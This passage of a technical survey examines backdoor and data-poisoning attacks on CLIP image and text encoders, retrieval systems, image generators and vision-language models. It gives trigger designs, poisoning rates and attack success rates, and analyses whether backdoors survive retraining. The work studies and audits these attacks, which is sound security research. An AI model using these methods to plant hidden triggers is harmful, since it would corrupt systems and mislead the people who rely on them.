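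Better-designed image triggers can overcome much of the difference between the models. In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) planted four backdoors at once, each with its own noise pattern and target text. They used the victim's image encoder to make the patterns easy to tell apart, then added poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data. On Qwen2.5-VL, the correct target appeared 95.55% of the time on Flickr30k and 98.53% on COCO. An earlier method, VL-Trojan, reached 40.75% and 0.05% in the same test. It often failed because one trigger produced another trigger's target.

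Comparisons between old and new models also have to allow for writing style. In BackdoorVLM, the original Qwen2.5-VL had a CIDEr score of 37.6 on COCO, far below LLaVA-1.5's 106.1, although it was better at answering questions. After fine-tuning on data that included COCO captions, its score rose to about 138, even with a backdoor. Most of that increase probably reflects a change in wording and length. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by having GPT-4o rate Qwen2.5-VL's captions instead of using CIDEr.

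Both sets of Qwen2.5-VL results come from attacks that poison a vision-language model's fine-tuning data. They don't show whether the model would inherit a backdoor from a compromised encoder, as LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 did in the BadVision tests. Whether it does would also depend on whether the developer keeps the encoder frozen or trains it further.

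## Retrieval, ranking and image generation through the text encoder

Many systems built on CLIP start from a user's text. Search engines and rerankers score images against a query such as "a lamb on the grass". Selectors choose the image that best fits the text from several that an image generator has made. Some image generators use CLIP's text encoder to turn the user's prompt into the vectors that guide generation.

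Zero-shot classification compares each new picture from outside with a fixed set of sentences, while a search engine usually compares a new text query with pictures already in its collection. An attacker targeting a search engine therefore has to get the trigger into either the query or the collection.

### When an image trigger never comes into play

Suppose a search engine uses an encoder with the BadEncoder backdoor, which makes it embed pictures with a white square as trucks. If none of the engine's stored photographs contains the square, their precomputed embeddings are almost the same as the clean encoder's. BadEncoder doesn't alter the text encoder, so a search for "dog" returns nearly the same results as it would without the backdoor. Nothing activates the backdoor, which fits the near-zero retrieval scores that Xiang and colleagues measured for backdoors of this kind.

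A generator that takes only text doesn't use CLIP's image encoder at all, so a backdoor there cannot affect it.

### Planted images in a searched collection

If outsiders can add pictures to the collection, as they can on many shopping and photo-sharing sites, an attacker could put the trigger on an advertisement or an offensive picture and upload it. The compromised encoder would give the picture a truck-like embedding, so it could appear in the results of an ordinary search for "truck".

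Getting a triggered picture to the top of the results is harder than fooling a classifier, because the picture has to match the query "truck" better than other pictures do, including those of real trucks. A similarity of 0.27 with the query might be more than enough to fool a classifier, but if 5,000 real photographs of trucks score higher, hardly anyone will scroll far enough to see the triggered picture.

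How high a planted picture ranks therefore depends on the type of backdoor. BadEncoder copies the embedding of a reference picture, so a planted picture should rank about where the reference picture would. A backdoor that ties the trigger to captions could push the picture higher if it is as strong as the form Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe, in which a triggered image fits the target caption unusually well. The attacker could also upload many triggered pictures. They would get similar scores, so if one ranked near the top, the rest might fill the first page.

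If the operator replaces the compromised encoder with a clean copy but keeps the stored embeddings, a planted picture's false embedding stays in the index until someone recomputes it.

These are inferences from how the backdoors work. The near-zero retrieval scores don't show whether they are correct, because Xiang and colleagues allow for a trigger in either the image or the text in that test and don't state whether the stored images contained one.

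Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, tested a related attack, later called mmPoison, that needs no trigger. They trained OpenAI's CLIP further on captioned photographs and added pairs that matched captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. They wanted searches about sheep to return aeroplanes, including pictures the model had not seen in training. In a second dataset, they tried to make searches about boats return dogs.

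They measured success with Hit@K, the share of queries for which at least one target image is among the first K results. If the best-placed target image for query *i* has rank *rᵢ*, then over N queries

$$\text{Hit@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[r_i \le K]$$

They also report the average of *rᵢ*, which is lower when the attack works better. To find out which encoder learned the false link, they repeated the attack with one encoder frozen.

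| Encoders trained on the poisoned data | Sheep queries: aeroplane in top 10 | Sheep queries: average best rank | Boat queries: dog in top 10 | Boat queries: average best rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (original CLIP) | 3.2% | 47.9 | 14.0% | 126.7 |
| Image encoder only | 92.0% | 3.0 | 46.0% | 17.6 |
| Text encoder only | 91.2% | 3.5 | 50.0% | 23.2 |
| Both | 93.6% | 2.2 | 51.6% | 15.3 |

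The attack used 125 poisoned pairs for the sheep (0.08% of the data) and 1,420 for the boats (about 0.24%). Ordinary searches worked about as well as they did in a model trained on clean data.

Either encoder could learn the false link on its own, unlike in the patch backdoors described earlier, where only the image encoder carried the effect. This attack uses no patch. The captions all concern sheep and the pictures all show aeroplanes, so training can bring them together by moving the embeddings of either group.

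Yang and colleagues also tried to promote one photograph of an aeroplane. It appeared in the top ten for 96.8% of the sheep captions, compared with 3.2% for randomly chosen captions. So a small amount of poisoned data can lift a chosen picture above many genuine matches. But the collections were small, with 3,900 images in the boat test, and a web-scale collection would contain far more competing images.

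This attack is also less flexible than one with planted triggers. The single photograph had to be in the training data, whereas an attacker with a working image trigger could promote new pictures at any time. Every search about sheep also returns wrong results, so anyone who tries one will notice.

### Triggered queries from poisoned captions

An attacker can also put the trigger in the text. *ToxicTextCLIP* added pictures of boats to the training data, with captions that described other things and ended in a trigger. The captions have little in common except the trigger, so training links the trigger to boats. This is the reverse of Carlini and Terzis's patch attack.

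The study trained CLIP models from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, using two triggers, a rare word and a polite sentence asking for high-quality results. To test a model, the researchers added the trigger to COCO captions, searched with them, and counted how often an image of a boat ranked first.

| Training data | Trigger | No attack | Poisoned captions chosen at random | *ToxicTextCLIP* |
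|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | word | 0.38% | 72.13% | 92.66% |
| Conceptual Captions | sentence | 0.38% | 64.41% | 98.68% |
| YFCC | word | 0.38% | 50.47% | 70.62% |
| YFCC | sentence | 0.38% | 67.04% | 79.10% |

The baseline is close to zero, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the success. The word trigger needed only 20 pictures of boats with five captions each, or 0.01% of the data. Even randomly chosen captions worked fairly well. *ToxicTextCLIP* improved on them by selecting captions whose background details suited the attack and generating more variants.

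In a separate experiment without a trigger, the attack made the model assign 23 of 24 pictures (95.83%) to the wrong class chosen for each, compared with 15 for mmPoison. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point on Conceptual Captions. It started at only 33.43%, so these models were much weaker than OpenAI's CLIP.

Two training-time defences, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, reduced the backdoor's success but did not remove it. RoCLIP often matches an image with a similar caption from a pool instead of its own, and SafeCLIP tries to separate suspicious image-caption pairs from safe ones. On Conceptual Captions, an image of a boat still ranked first for 91.15% of queries with the sentence trigger under RoCLIP and 60.96% under SafeCLIP. With the word trigger, the figures were 48.21% and 29.72%.

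Xiang and colleagues got a much weaker result when they reproduced the attack on OpenAI's finished CLIP. They tried eight settings and kept the one that did best on a version of the attack's own test. Even then, the target reached the top five for only 21.5% of triggered queries, compared with at least 91% in the original study. In other text-driven uses, adding the trigger to queries made the target rank first less often, by 5.0 percentage points in reranking and 12.5 points in a retrieval test. They conclude that poisoning the captions doesn't necessarily give an attacker control over the text encoder.

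That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence about the original attack. The reproduced backdoor barely worked on its own test, so there was little effect to carry over to other uses. The reranking test also left the trigger almost no room to raise the target's rank. In the first version that Xiang and colleagues reproduced, the target already came first for 98.5% of queries without the trigger, and for 96.0% with it. The original study's 98.68% was also measured on text queries in an image search. The results may differ because a finished encoder trained on 400 million pairs could be harder to change with a few poisoned captions than one that is still learning, but neither study tested this directly.

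### BadTextTower: altering only the text encoder

An attacker who can edit a checkpoint doesn't have to rely on poisoned captions. Xiang and colleagues built BadTextTower, which changes the text encoder's weights and leaves the image encoder alone. Their main example makes a query about cars behave like a query about aeroplanes when a meaningless four-letter word precedes it. For a picture *x* of an aeroplane, the compromised model should give scores such that

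$$s(x, \text{trigger + car}) \approx s(x, \text{aeroplane}) \gg s(x, \text{car})$$

The training also keeps ordinary text embeddings close to their original positions. It makes the trigger word less likely to match pictures of anything else or change the meaning of unrelated queries, so the word should not simply become a synonym for "aeroplane".

Xiang and colleagues used several measures, because the text encoder's output leads to a different kind of decision in each use.

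| Use | What the measure counts | Without the attack | With the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with a triggered sentence | aeroplane pictures that fit the triggered car sentence best (query hijack rate) | 0.001 | 0.991 | +0.990 |
| Search in COCO | queries with an aeroplane in first place | 0 | 0.525 | +0.525 |
| Reranking ten COCO images | queries with the aeroplane in first place | not reported | not reported | +0.890 |
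| Choosing among generated images | groups in which the selector picks the target | 0.248 | 1.000 | +0.752 |

To measure the query hijack rate, Xiang and colleagues replaced the car sentence among CIFAR-10's ten class sentences with its triggered version. The triggered car sentence outscored the ordinary aeroplane sentence on 99.1% of the aeroplane pictures.

The COCO search test used 200 queries about cars and a pool of 5,000 images, 250 of which showed aeroplanes. Xiang and colleagues report only how much the trigger changed the success rates, but the share of queries with an aeroplane in the top five rose by 1.000, so it must have gone from none to all. This means that no query had an aeroplane in first place without the trigger, so the trigger put one there for 105 of the 200 queries. Any of the 250 aeroplanes counted as a success, which is an easier goal than promoting one particular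 image.

In the selection test, an unmodified Stable Diffusion model generated 500 groups of six images, with one target image per group. The clean selector picked the target in 24.8% of groups, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Since the query was presumably about cars, this suggests that many groups had no image that matched it well. An ordinary service would generate all its candidates from the user's prompt, and a prompt about a car would rarely produce an aeroplane. The gain of 0.752 therefore probably overstates the effect on such a service.

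The backdoor did not affect systems that use only the image encoder. A classifier trained on that encoder's embeddings had a target success rate of 0.0017.

A high query hijack rate alone doesn't show which encoder contains the backdoor. When Xiang and colleagues trained only the image encoder in the same way, the rate was also 0.991. Presumably, the image encoder had learned to move aeroplane pictures towards the embedding that a clean text encoder gives the triggered sentence. That version was much weaker in a reranking test, where it raised the target's first-place rate by 0.215, compared with 0.965 for BadTextTower. Swapping encoders gave clearer evidence of the backdoor's location, because the hijack rate was 0.991 whenever the compromised text encoder was present and 0.001 when it was not.

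All these tests used one small version of CLIP. The hijack rate stayed between 0.991 and 0.994 when Xiang and colleagues replaced cars with birds or cats and tried a second trigger word, but the target was always an aeroplane.

### Backdoored text encoders in image generators

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, put backdoors into the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4. This generator makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and the text embeddings guide each step. If the encoder represents a prompt about boats as a prompt about another subject, an unmodified generator will draw that subject instead.

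The attack manipulates prompt embeddings in the same way that BadEncoder manipulates image embeddings. The altered encoder gives a triggered prompt almost the same embedding as the clean encoder gives the attacker's chosen text, while ordinary prompts keep their original embeddings. The altered encoder therefore works with a generator that someone else has already trained, and the attacker doesn't need access to the generator or its training data.

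One of the triggers was the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks the same as the Latin one but has a different character code. In the paper's main example, replacing one Latin "o" with it in a prompt about boats on a lake produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a malicious tool for improving prompts could insert such letters, or that people might copy prompts that already contain them. Ordinary words, names and emojis can also serve as triggers.

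Some of the backdoors replaced the whole prompt, while others changed only one aspect of the picture, for example by making it black and white. A user would probably notice an unrequested image of Rick Astley, but partial changes can be much harder to spot, particularly if they add a bias, such as always showing men with a certain attribute.

Changing one character in the prompt was usually enough for the attack to work, but sometimes traces of the original prompt remained until several characters had changed. Attribute backdoors sometimes failed to alter people with a very distinctive appearance, such as celebrities. Struppek and colleagues judged success partly by inspecting the images and partly by using a clean CLIP model to measure how well the images matched the target text, so their results have no direct equivalent of an attack success rate. With 32 backdoors in one encoder, the triggers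 still reliably produced the intended content, and zero-shot accuracy on ordinary ImageNet prompts fell only slightly from 69.82%.

They also used the encoder with 32 backdoors, unchanged, in a search engine for LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. When they ran the same query 32 times with a different trigger character each time, the engine returned images close to the corresponding target texts. This small demonstration had already shown that one altered text encoder could affect both generation and search, although Xiang and colleagues present BadTextTower as filling a gap left by earlier CLIP backdoors. BadTextTower added measurements and comparisons with clean queries.

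The same technique can also be used for protection. Struppek and colleagues turned words associated with nudity into triggers that made the encoder treat the prompt as empty text, so the generator no longer drew what those words described. Other prompts, such as one about taking a shower, could still produce nudity.

Newer generators often combine several text encoders, so an altered CLIP encoder may supply only part of the guidance. FLUX uses two, Stable Diffusion 3 uses three and HiDream-I1 uses four, including encoders based on large language models. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, tested all seven combinations of one or more compromised encoders in Stable Diffusion 3. They tried to replace the whole prompt, an object, the visual style or an action.

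Which encoders an attacker had to alter to match the effect of altering all three depended on the attacker's aim. Chen and colleagues also found that small add-on modules with fewer than 0.2% of the encoders' parameters could carry an effective backdoor while the original weights stayed frozen. An earlier attack called TWIST had turned a dog into a cat in FLUX by altering only T5-XXL, one of the generator's two encoders. T5-XXL is a language model unrelated to CLIP, so a builder who checks only the CLIP component could miss a backdoor elsewhere in the generator.

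## How many uses one compromised checkpoint affects

Most of the experiments described so far tested one use at a time, often with a different checkpoint for each. Jia and colleagues attacked CLIP for both zero-shot and trained classifiers, but they mostly chose different targets for the two. They used "stop sign" and "priority sign" for traffic signs, and "zero" and "one" for house numbers. The high success rates show that BadEncoder can work in both uses, but not that a builder who downloads one checkpoint would inherit the backdoor in both.

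To find out how many uses one compromised checkpoint affects, researchers have to keep the checkpoint fixed and change only how a system uses it. Xiang and colleagues did this in their June 2026 audit, DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation). They reproduced five published attacks: BadEncoder, the two attacks named BadCLIP, Carlini and Terzis's poisoned image-caption pairs, and ToxicTextCLIP. They also tested BadTextTower, their own backdoor in the text encoder. All six checkpoints started from OpenAI's weights for ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, and stayed frozen during the audit, so a difference between two uses can't come from further training.

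Before auditing a reproduced checkpoint, Bai and colleagues tested it on the kind of task its attack was designed for. The audit therefore measures how many uses a working backdoor affects, not how often an attempt to plant one succeeds. When they reproduced BadEncoder, it succeeded 99.96% of the time with 50,000 images but only 17.39% with 1,000.

### When a test is valid

An attack success rate means little if the trigger cannot reach the system being tested. BadTextTower's trigger is a word, and a classifier trained on image embeddings never receives words, so a success rate of zero would not show how well the classifier resists the backdoor.

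Xiang and colleagues therefore report a number only when a test meets certain conditions. The system must use a CLIP output that the attack could affect, be able to receive the trigger through its normal input, and be able to produce the attacker's target outcome. If the result is a change from normal behaviour, the test also needs a clean case for comparison. When any condition fails, they mark the combination "not applicable" instead of zero.

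"Unaffected" is a finding: the trigger went in, the target outcome was possible, and it didn't happen more often than usual. "Not applicable" means that nobody could have observed the attack in that test. Mixing the two up would make a checkpoint look safer than it is. BadEncoder has three valid scores in the audit, and their average is 0.67. Counting its three "not applicable" entries as zeros would halve the average to 0.33, although nothing about the checkpoint would have changed. (Xiang and colleagues don't average the scores at all, because the scores measure different kinds of outcome.)

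The label "not applicable" also depends on the test setup. The researchers give one search test this label for image backdoors because the attacker in that test can change only the written query. An attacker could use an image trigger against a shop's search if it let visitors upload a photograph.

### The results

The target in the audit's standard setting was "aeroplane", and most of the tests used CIFAR-10. The table gives the scores for all six uses. The reranking column shows the change in how often the target came first.

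| Backdoor | Zero-shot classification | Classifier trained on image embeddings | Image-text retrieval | Classification with a triggered sentence | Search with a triggered query | Reranking with a triggered query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Liang's BadCLIP | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Poisoned image-caption pairs | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
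| Bai's BadCLIP | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | n/a | 0.0009 | n/a | n/a | −0.025 |
| BadTextTower | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.991 | 1.000 | +0.965 |

The three backdoors in the image encoder's weights succeeded almost every time against both zero-shot and trained classifiers. The attack success rate with a clean checkpoint is about 0.099, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the success. When Xiang and colleagues repeated these attacks with three random seeds, the zero-shot scores varied by no more than about 0.0002. A builder who used one of these checkpoints for both a zero-shot and a trained classifier would have had the same backdoor in both.

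By the audit's own criteria, each of these three checkpoints affects two of the three uses that could be tested. This is limited evidence for judging breadth, since half of the table's 36 entries are "not applicable" and no checkpoint has more than three scores.

The audit sometimes applies the validity conditions inconsistently. ToxicTextCLIP and BadTextTower both have text triggers, but the audit gives ToxicTextCLIP a zero-shot score of 0.0971 and marks BadTextTower "n/a". The ToxicTextCLIP score is at the baseline, so it adds little information. Xiang and colleagues also mark the trained classifier "n/a" for BadTextTower in this table but report a score of 0.0017 for it elsewhere.

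### The encoder-swap test

The table shows which uses a backdoor affects but not which part of the checkpoint is responsible. To find that part, Xiang and colleagues recombined the image and text encoders of a clean checkpoint and a compromised one. They kept CLIP's scaling factor at its clean value in every combination. The encoders can be recombined because both checkpoints have the same architecture and started from the same weights, so the image embeddings of one still align with the text embeddings of the other.

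For BadEncoder, triggered pictures got the target label at a rate of 0.0988 when both encoders were clean. The rate rose to 0.9998 when the image encoder came from the compromised checkpoint, whether or not the text encoder did too. Taking only the text encoder from that checkpoint left the rate at 0.0988, so the effect comes from the image encoder.

Xiang and colleagues turn this reading into a rule. Write *a₀₀* for the rate with both encoders clean, *a₁₀* with only the image encoder compromised, *a₀₁* with only the text encoder compromised, and *a₁₁* with both. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they compute

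$$R_{\text{image}} = \frac{a_{10}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}}, \qquad R_{\text{text}} = \frac{a_{01}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}}, \qquad R_{\text{joint}} = \frac{a_{11}-\max(a_{10},\,a_{01})}{a_{11}-a_{00}}$$

The three ratios are the shares of the full effect that come from the image encoder alone, the text encoder alone, and only the two together. For BadEncoder, the full effect is 0.9998 − 0.0988 = 0.9010, and the ratios are 1, 0 and 0. The rule assigns a backdoor to one encoder if that encoder's ratio is above 0.70 and at least 0.20 higher than the next highest.

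The full effect also has to be at least 0.05, because ratios of tiny numbers can mislead. ToxicTextCLIP showed no effect, scoring 0.0013 with clean encoders and 0.0009 with compromised ones. Yet all three of its ratios are 0.5, which might look like a backdoor spread evenly over the checkpoint.

Xiang and colleagues used the swap results to predict which uses each backdoor would affect, and the predictions were correct in all four cases the rule covers. They caution that four cases are a small sample. For the image backdoors, the swap test is itself a test of zero-shot classification, so only the trained classifier checks the prediction independently. The swap test is also of little use to an ordinary builder, who would need to know the trigger to run it.

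### Why the retrieval scores need care

The scores of 0.0001 may not show that an image backdoor can leave a whole use unaffected. Zero-shot classification is already a small retrieval task, in which the system searches ten sentences for the one that best fits a picture. If a triggered picture of a dog best fits "a photo of an airplane", it should also tend to retrieve captions about airplanes from a larger collection. It would be strange for the same checkpoint to score 0.9998 on one task and 0.0001 on the other if the trigger was in the picture both times.

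The most likely explanation is that the image trigger wasn't used. Xiang and colleagues don't say how it entered the test, but they describe the result as retrieval with text queries. Another possibility is that only one particular item counted as the target. They give no score for a clean checkpoint in these entries, so it is harder to tell which explanation is right.

Other experiments support the view that image backdoors work in retrieval when the picture is the query. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor-removal method against six attacks on CLIP. When COCO pictures were used to retrieve captions, the method cut attack success by 97.58% on average. This figure seems to be in percentage points, since they call a fall from 98.36% to 0.49% a cut of 97.87%. If so, triggered pictures must have retrieved the attacker's text at least 97.58% of the time, on average,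 before the removal.

Bai and colleagues also tested their own attack on Flickr30k retrieval, where triggered pictures retrieved the target first 98.3% of the time. The same attack scored 0.0010 in the audit's retrieval test. Bai and colleagues' system kept the malicious prompt, which the audit's ordinary test presumably didn't, so the difference may come from the missing prompt as well as from where the trigger was. On ordinary pictures, their system ranked the correct caption first 85.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% for unmodified CLIP.

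The audit's results for text-driven search and reranking in COCO have a similar problem. Xiang and colleagues report a change of exactly zero for all four attacks with image triggers, but the trigger in those tests was a word placed before the query, which should not activate an image backdoor. By the audit's own conditions, "not applicable" would have been a better entry than zero.

The image backdoors did change the results when the audit used the checkpoints to select images from fixed groups. The clean checkpoint picked the target in 24.8% of groups, and the checkpoint trained on poisoned image-caption pairs picked it in 11.2%. The description of this test includes no image trigger, so the drop probably comes from the general effects of the extra training. It isn't evidence that the backdoor helps or hinders an attacker.

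None of these retrieval scores gives any reason to think that searching by picture is safe.

### The score for Bai's BadCLIP

The table's results for Bai's BadCLIP are also odd. The attack scores 1.0000 with a classifier trained on image embeddings but only 0.0973 in zero-shot classification. Bai's original attack leaves the image encoder unchanged, yet taken at face value, these scores would mean that a builder who reuses only the image encoder inherits the full backdoor.

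In the details of their audit, Xiang and colleagues also list the 1.0000 for "downstream classification" as the result of the attack's own protocol, in which the malicious prompt and the trigger are both present. A classifier trained on image embeddings has no written prompt, so their test with the trigger alone matches it best. In that test, the model predicted the target label at a rate of 0.0998, no higher than the 0.1019 with neither prompt nor trigger. The 1.0000 therefore appears to come from the attack's own test, and it shouldn't count as a case of a backdoor carrying over to feature extraction. This contradicts Xiang and colleagues' statement that the attack remains fully exposed when a system reuses the image features. It fits much better with their other conclusion, that the attack needs its prompt and trigger together.

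Some doubt remains about what they tested. If their reproduction left CLIP's weights unchanged, it should have selected exactly the same images as clean CLIP when given an ordinary query. Instead, it picked the target in 24.6% of groups, compared with 24.8% for clean CLIP, and in 35.3% compared with 38.4% in another set. Either the weights had changed or the malicious prompt was still in use. A direct test would train a classifier on the image encoder's output, without the malicious prompt, and add the trigger to the test images.

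A builder who inherits Bai's attack in its original form therefore needs to discard the prompt generator, not the image encoder. The correction doesn't affect the scores for the other three image-triggered attacks.

### One small model and ten classes

The audit used a single architecture, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models could behave differently. Their paper is a preprint, and they say they have not archived the sample of COCO images for public release, which would make that part of the audit harder to repeat exactly.

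There is evidence that backdoors work in other architectures. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) extended the BadCLIP attack by Liang's group and tested it on five families of image-text model, with an average success rate above 99%. Different architectures need different weights, so these results come from several checkpoints. They don't extend the audit or show how many uses one checkpoint affects. The trigger, which resembles a QR code, succeeded 99.99% of the time in digital images but only 65.03% of the time in physical tests, so a use that is fully exposed in a digital test may be harder to attack through a camera.

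The choice of CIFAR-10 may matter more than the choice of model. Both classification tests use the target "aeroplane", a label the attacker knew would exist, so they compare two ways of doing much the same task. They don't show what a trigger aimed at aeroplanes would do to a classifier for flowers or tissue samples.

Ten broad classes could also make the backdoor carry over more easily from zero-shot to trained classifiers. When Sun and colleagues plotted the image embeddings from Liang's BadCLIP for ten categories, the triggered pictures formed a group of their own and didn't merge with real pictures of the target. A trained classifier has seen no examples in that region, so its answer there depends on which class happens to be the best fit. With only ten classes, the target may win easily. With a thousand, some other class could lie closer. (Plots of this kind squeeze hundreds of dimensions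 into two and can distort distances, so this is a reason for caution, not a refutation.)

In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, a backdoor that fooled the zero-shot classifier sometimes failed against the trained classifiers, which had 1,000 classes. In the audit, the same type of attack scored 1.0000 in both uses. Possible reasons for the difference include the number of classes and the audit's use of finished weights as a starting point.

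### Captioning and the other missing uses

Five of the six uses in the audit's main table depend on the image-text score, and the sixth depends on the pooled image embedding. None uses the grid of features that a language model or a detector usually receives. The audit doesn't test captioning, question answering, object detection or image generation.

No published study appears to have tested one backdoored checkpoint on all three of zero-shot classification, feature extraction and captioning. The results for BadEncoder come closest to covering these uses, but different groups obtained them with different encoders. On CLIP, the attack almost always worked in classification, but Liu and Zhang found the attacker's target in only 0% to 4% of LLaVA-1.5's captions. In object detection, with another encoder, the attack succeeded 0.40% of the time. These results suggest that BadEncoder works for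 some uses of an encoder but not others. They can't establish this for any single checkpoint, because a weak caption result might come from a badly made backdoor that would have failed at classification too.

The audit also used ViT-B/32, whereas LLaVA uses the larger ViT-L/14, so the audit's image encoder can't simply be swapped into LLaVA. A test combining the studies would have to plant the backdoor in a larger encoder or train a new connector for the small one. It would also have to report the content of captions that didn't name the target, since a caption can be badly wrong without naming it.

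### A comparison from adversarial examples

The broadest evidence that one weakness can affect many uses of CLIP comes from adversarial examples, not backdoors. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) altered pictures to fool more than 20 models built on CLIP, across image segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering. They had no access to those models and used only a public CLIP image encoder, changing each colour value by at most about 3% of its range.

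The method splits the picture into patches and adjusts the noise until the encoder's features for each patch point as far as possible from their original direction. The noise isn't designed to produce any particular wrong answer. The table shows some of the results for noise computed with two public encoders.

| Task and model | Measure | Clean pictures | Noise from ViT-B/16 | Noise from ConvNeXt-L |
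|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, SAN | overlap with the correct regions (%) | 54.07 | 6.13 | 30.81 |
| Detection, Detic, classes seen in training | average precision (%) | 51.10 | 20.12 | 15.37 |
| Detection, Detic, new classes | average precision (%) | 27.81 | 5.17 | 3.87 |
| Captioning, CapDec | CIDEr | 92.4 | 40.6 | 29.7 |
| Captioning, LLaVA | CIDEr | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| Question answering, LLaVA | accuracy (%) | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

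Scores fell on every task, but by very different amounts. With the ViT-B/16 noise, this version of SAN kept about a ninth of its score, while the question-answering models kept 67% of theirs on average. Hu and colleagues suggest that models often answer questions from patterns in language and rely less on the picture. Detectors' scores fell more on new classes than on classes seen in training, probably because detectors depend more on CLIP's general knowledge for new classes.

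The noise sometimes led different models to make the same mistake. In one example, most of them reported a person who wasn't there. A shared encoder can therefore cause the same error in several models as well as reduce their accuracy, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

These results show that distorted features can harm many kinds of system, but they don't show that a backdoor would do the same. The noise was computed for each picture and designed to disturb every patch in every layer of the encoder. Hu and colleagues found that disturbing only the last layer was less effective. Similarly, the backdoor confined to the last layer of a speech encoder did not affect some tasks. BadEncoder controls only the pooled embedding, so there is less reason to expect it to affect segmentation or detection.

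A weight-based backdoor affects only systems that contain the altered weights or something derived from them. Adversarial examples can also affect other systems. The noise worked on models whose encoders had a different architecture from the encoder used to compute the noise, including all the captioning and question-answering models.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) also describes a universal vulnerability in CLIP that affects the vision-language models built on it. A broad test of backdoors would therefore need a comparison with a clean checkpoint in every task, not only classification.

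## What further training does to an inherited backdoor

Xiang and colleagues kept their six checkpoints frozen during the audit, but many builders train a downloaded model further on their own data. Training on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor, because ordinary training only corrects mistakes on the training data, and clean data contain no pictures with the trigger.

A rough calculation makes this more precise. Let *m* be the margin by which the target outscores the best other label on a triggered picture, and let *L* be the training loss, which is the penalty for mistakes on clean data. Training changes the weights θ in small steps that reduce *L*. A step of size η changes the margin by about

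$$\Delta m \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta m \cdot \nabla_\theta L$$

The two gradients show how much *m* and *L* change when each weight changes slightly. If the gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor as strong as before. The backdoor fades only if the changes that help with ordinary pictures also happen to weaken it, and those changes could instead strengthen it.

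### A frozen encoder with new parts around it

There is little reason to expect a backdoor in the encoder to fade if the encoder stays frozen during further training. A triggered picture gets exactly the same embedding or feature grid as before, so training can change only how the next component responds. In the feature-extraction tests, training a small classifier on clean photographs didn't make it resist such features, and the same should hold for a connector. A learned prompt changes the embeddings of the class sentences but not the embedding of the picture.

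How far the captioning results apply to newer models depends on whether their developers also froze the encoder, as the developers of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 did. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, say that people who adapt a vision-language model to a new task typically train only the connector, leaving the encoder and language model fixed. The researchers did the same in their main tests of Qwen3-VL, a 2025 model. This kind of adaptation would not remove a backdoor already in the encoder's weights.

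But that describes what users do with a finished model. The developer may have retrained the encoder before release. If so, a backdoor would have had to survive that training. The results for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 therefore don't automatically apply to models from 2025 and 2026. A builder would have to check each stage of a model's training, since a developer can freeze the encoder in one stage and train it in the next.

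### Retraining a compromised connector

Clean training can fail to remove a backdoor even when it changes the weights that hold it. Yang and colleagues planted six kinds of backdoor in the connectors of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, each of which made the model output a fixed phrase. They then trained the connectors on 1,000 clean examples for two epochs. The table shows the percentage of triggered pictures that produced the phrase before and after this training.

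| Backdoor | LLaVA-1.5, captions | LLaVA-1.5, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.4 → 98.4 | 92.3 → 99.2 | 99.8 → 59.0 | 100 → 7.2 |
| Faint picture blended in | 97.9 → 93.2 | 98.8 → 98.1 | 95.7 → 19.3 | 97.5 → 0.2 |
| Slight warping | 98.6 → 96.3 | 95.7 → 87.5 | 99.8 → 4.9 | 96.8 → 0 |
| Hidden pattern, different in each picture | 98.4 → 83.6 | 99.2 → 94.3 | 99.4 → 36.9 | 99.8 → 0 |
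| TrojVLM | 100 → 96.1 | 99.8 → 99.0 | 100 → 96.1 | 100 → 0 |
| VLOOD | 81.6 → 28.3 | 99.4 → 95.5 | 99.8 → 91.0 | 100 → 94.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 kept nearly all of its backdoors after further training. The training also improved its captions on ordinary pictures in all six cases, so a builder would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

In the five cases in the last column where the phrase nearly disappeared, training removed the backdoor along with much of Qwen3-VL's ability to answer questions. Its score on ordinary questions fell by between 18 and 75 points. For the blended picture, it fell from 83.56 to 8.66. The result for slight warping in Qwen3-VL's captions is more encouraging, since attack success fell to 4.9% and caption quality stayed the same.

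### Fine-tuning the whole encoder

Training the encoder itself can change its response to the trigger, but how much varies widely between attacks. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned compromised CLIP models on 500,000 clean image-caption pairs for ten passes. In zero-shot classification on ImageNet, BadEncoder's success rate fell from 80.13% to 19.71%, while that of Liang's BadCLIP fell only from 98.36% to 86.03%. Four other attacks ended between 33.67% and 64.10%. With 1,000 classes, a clean model would pick the target about 0.1% of the time, so all the backdoors still worked to some degree. Liang's group had hoped that a tuned patch would help the backdoor survive cleaning, and the BadCLIP result is consistent with that.

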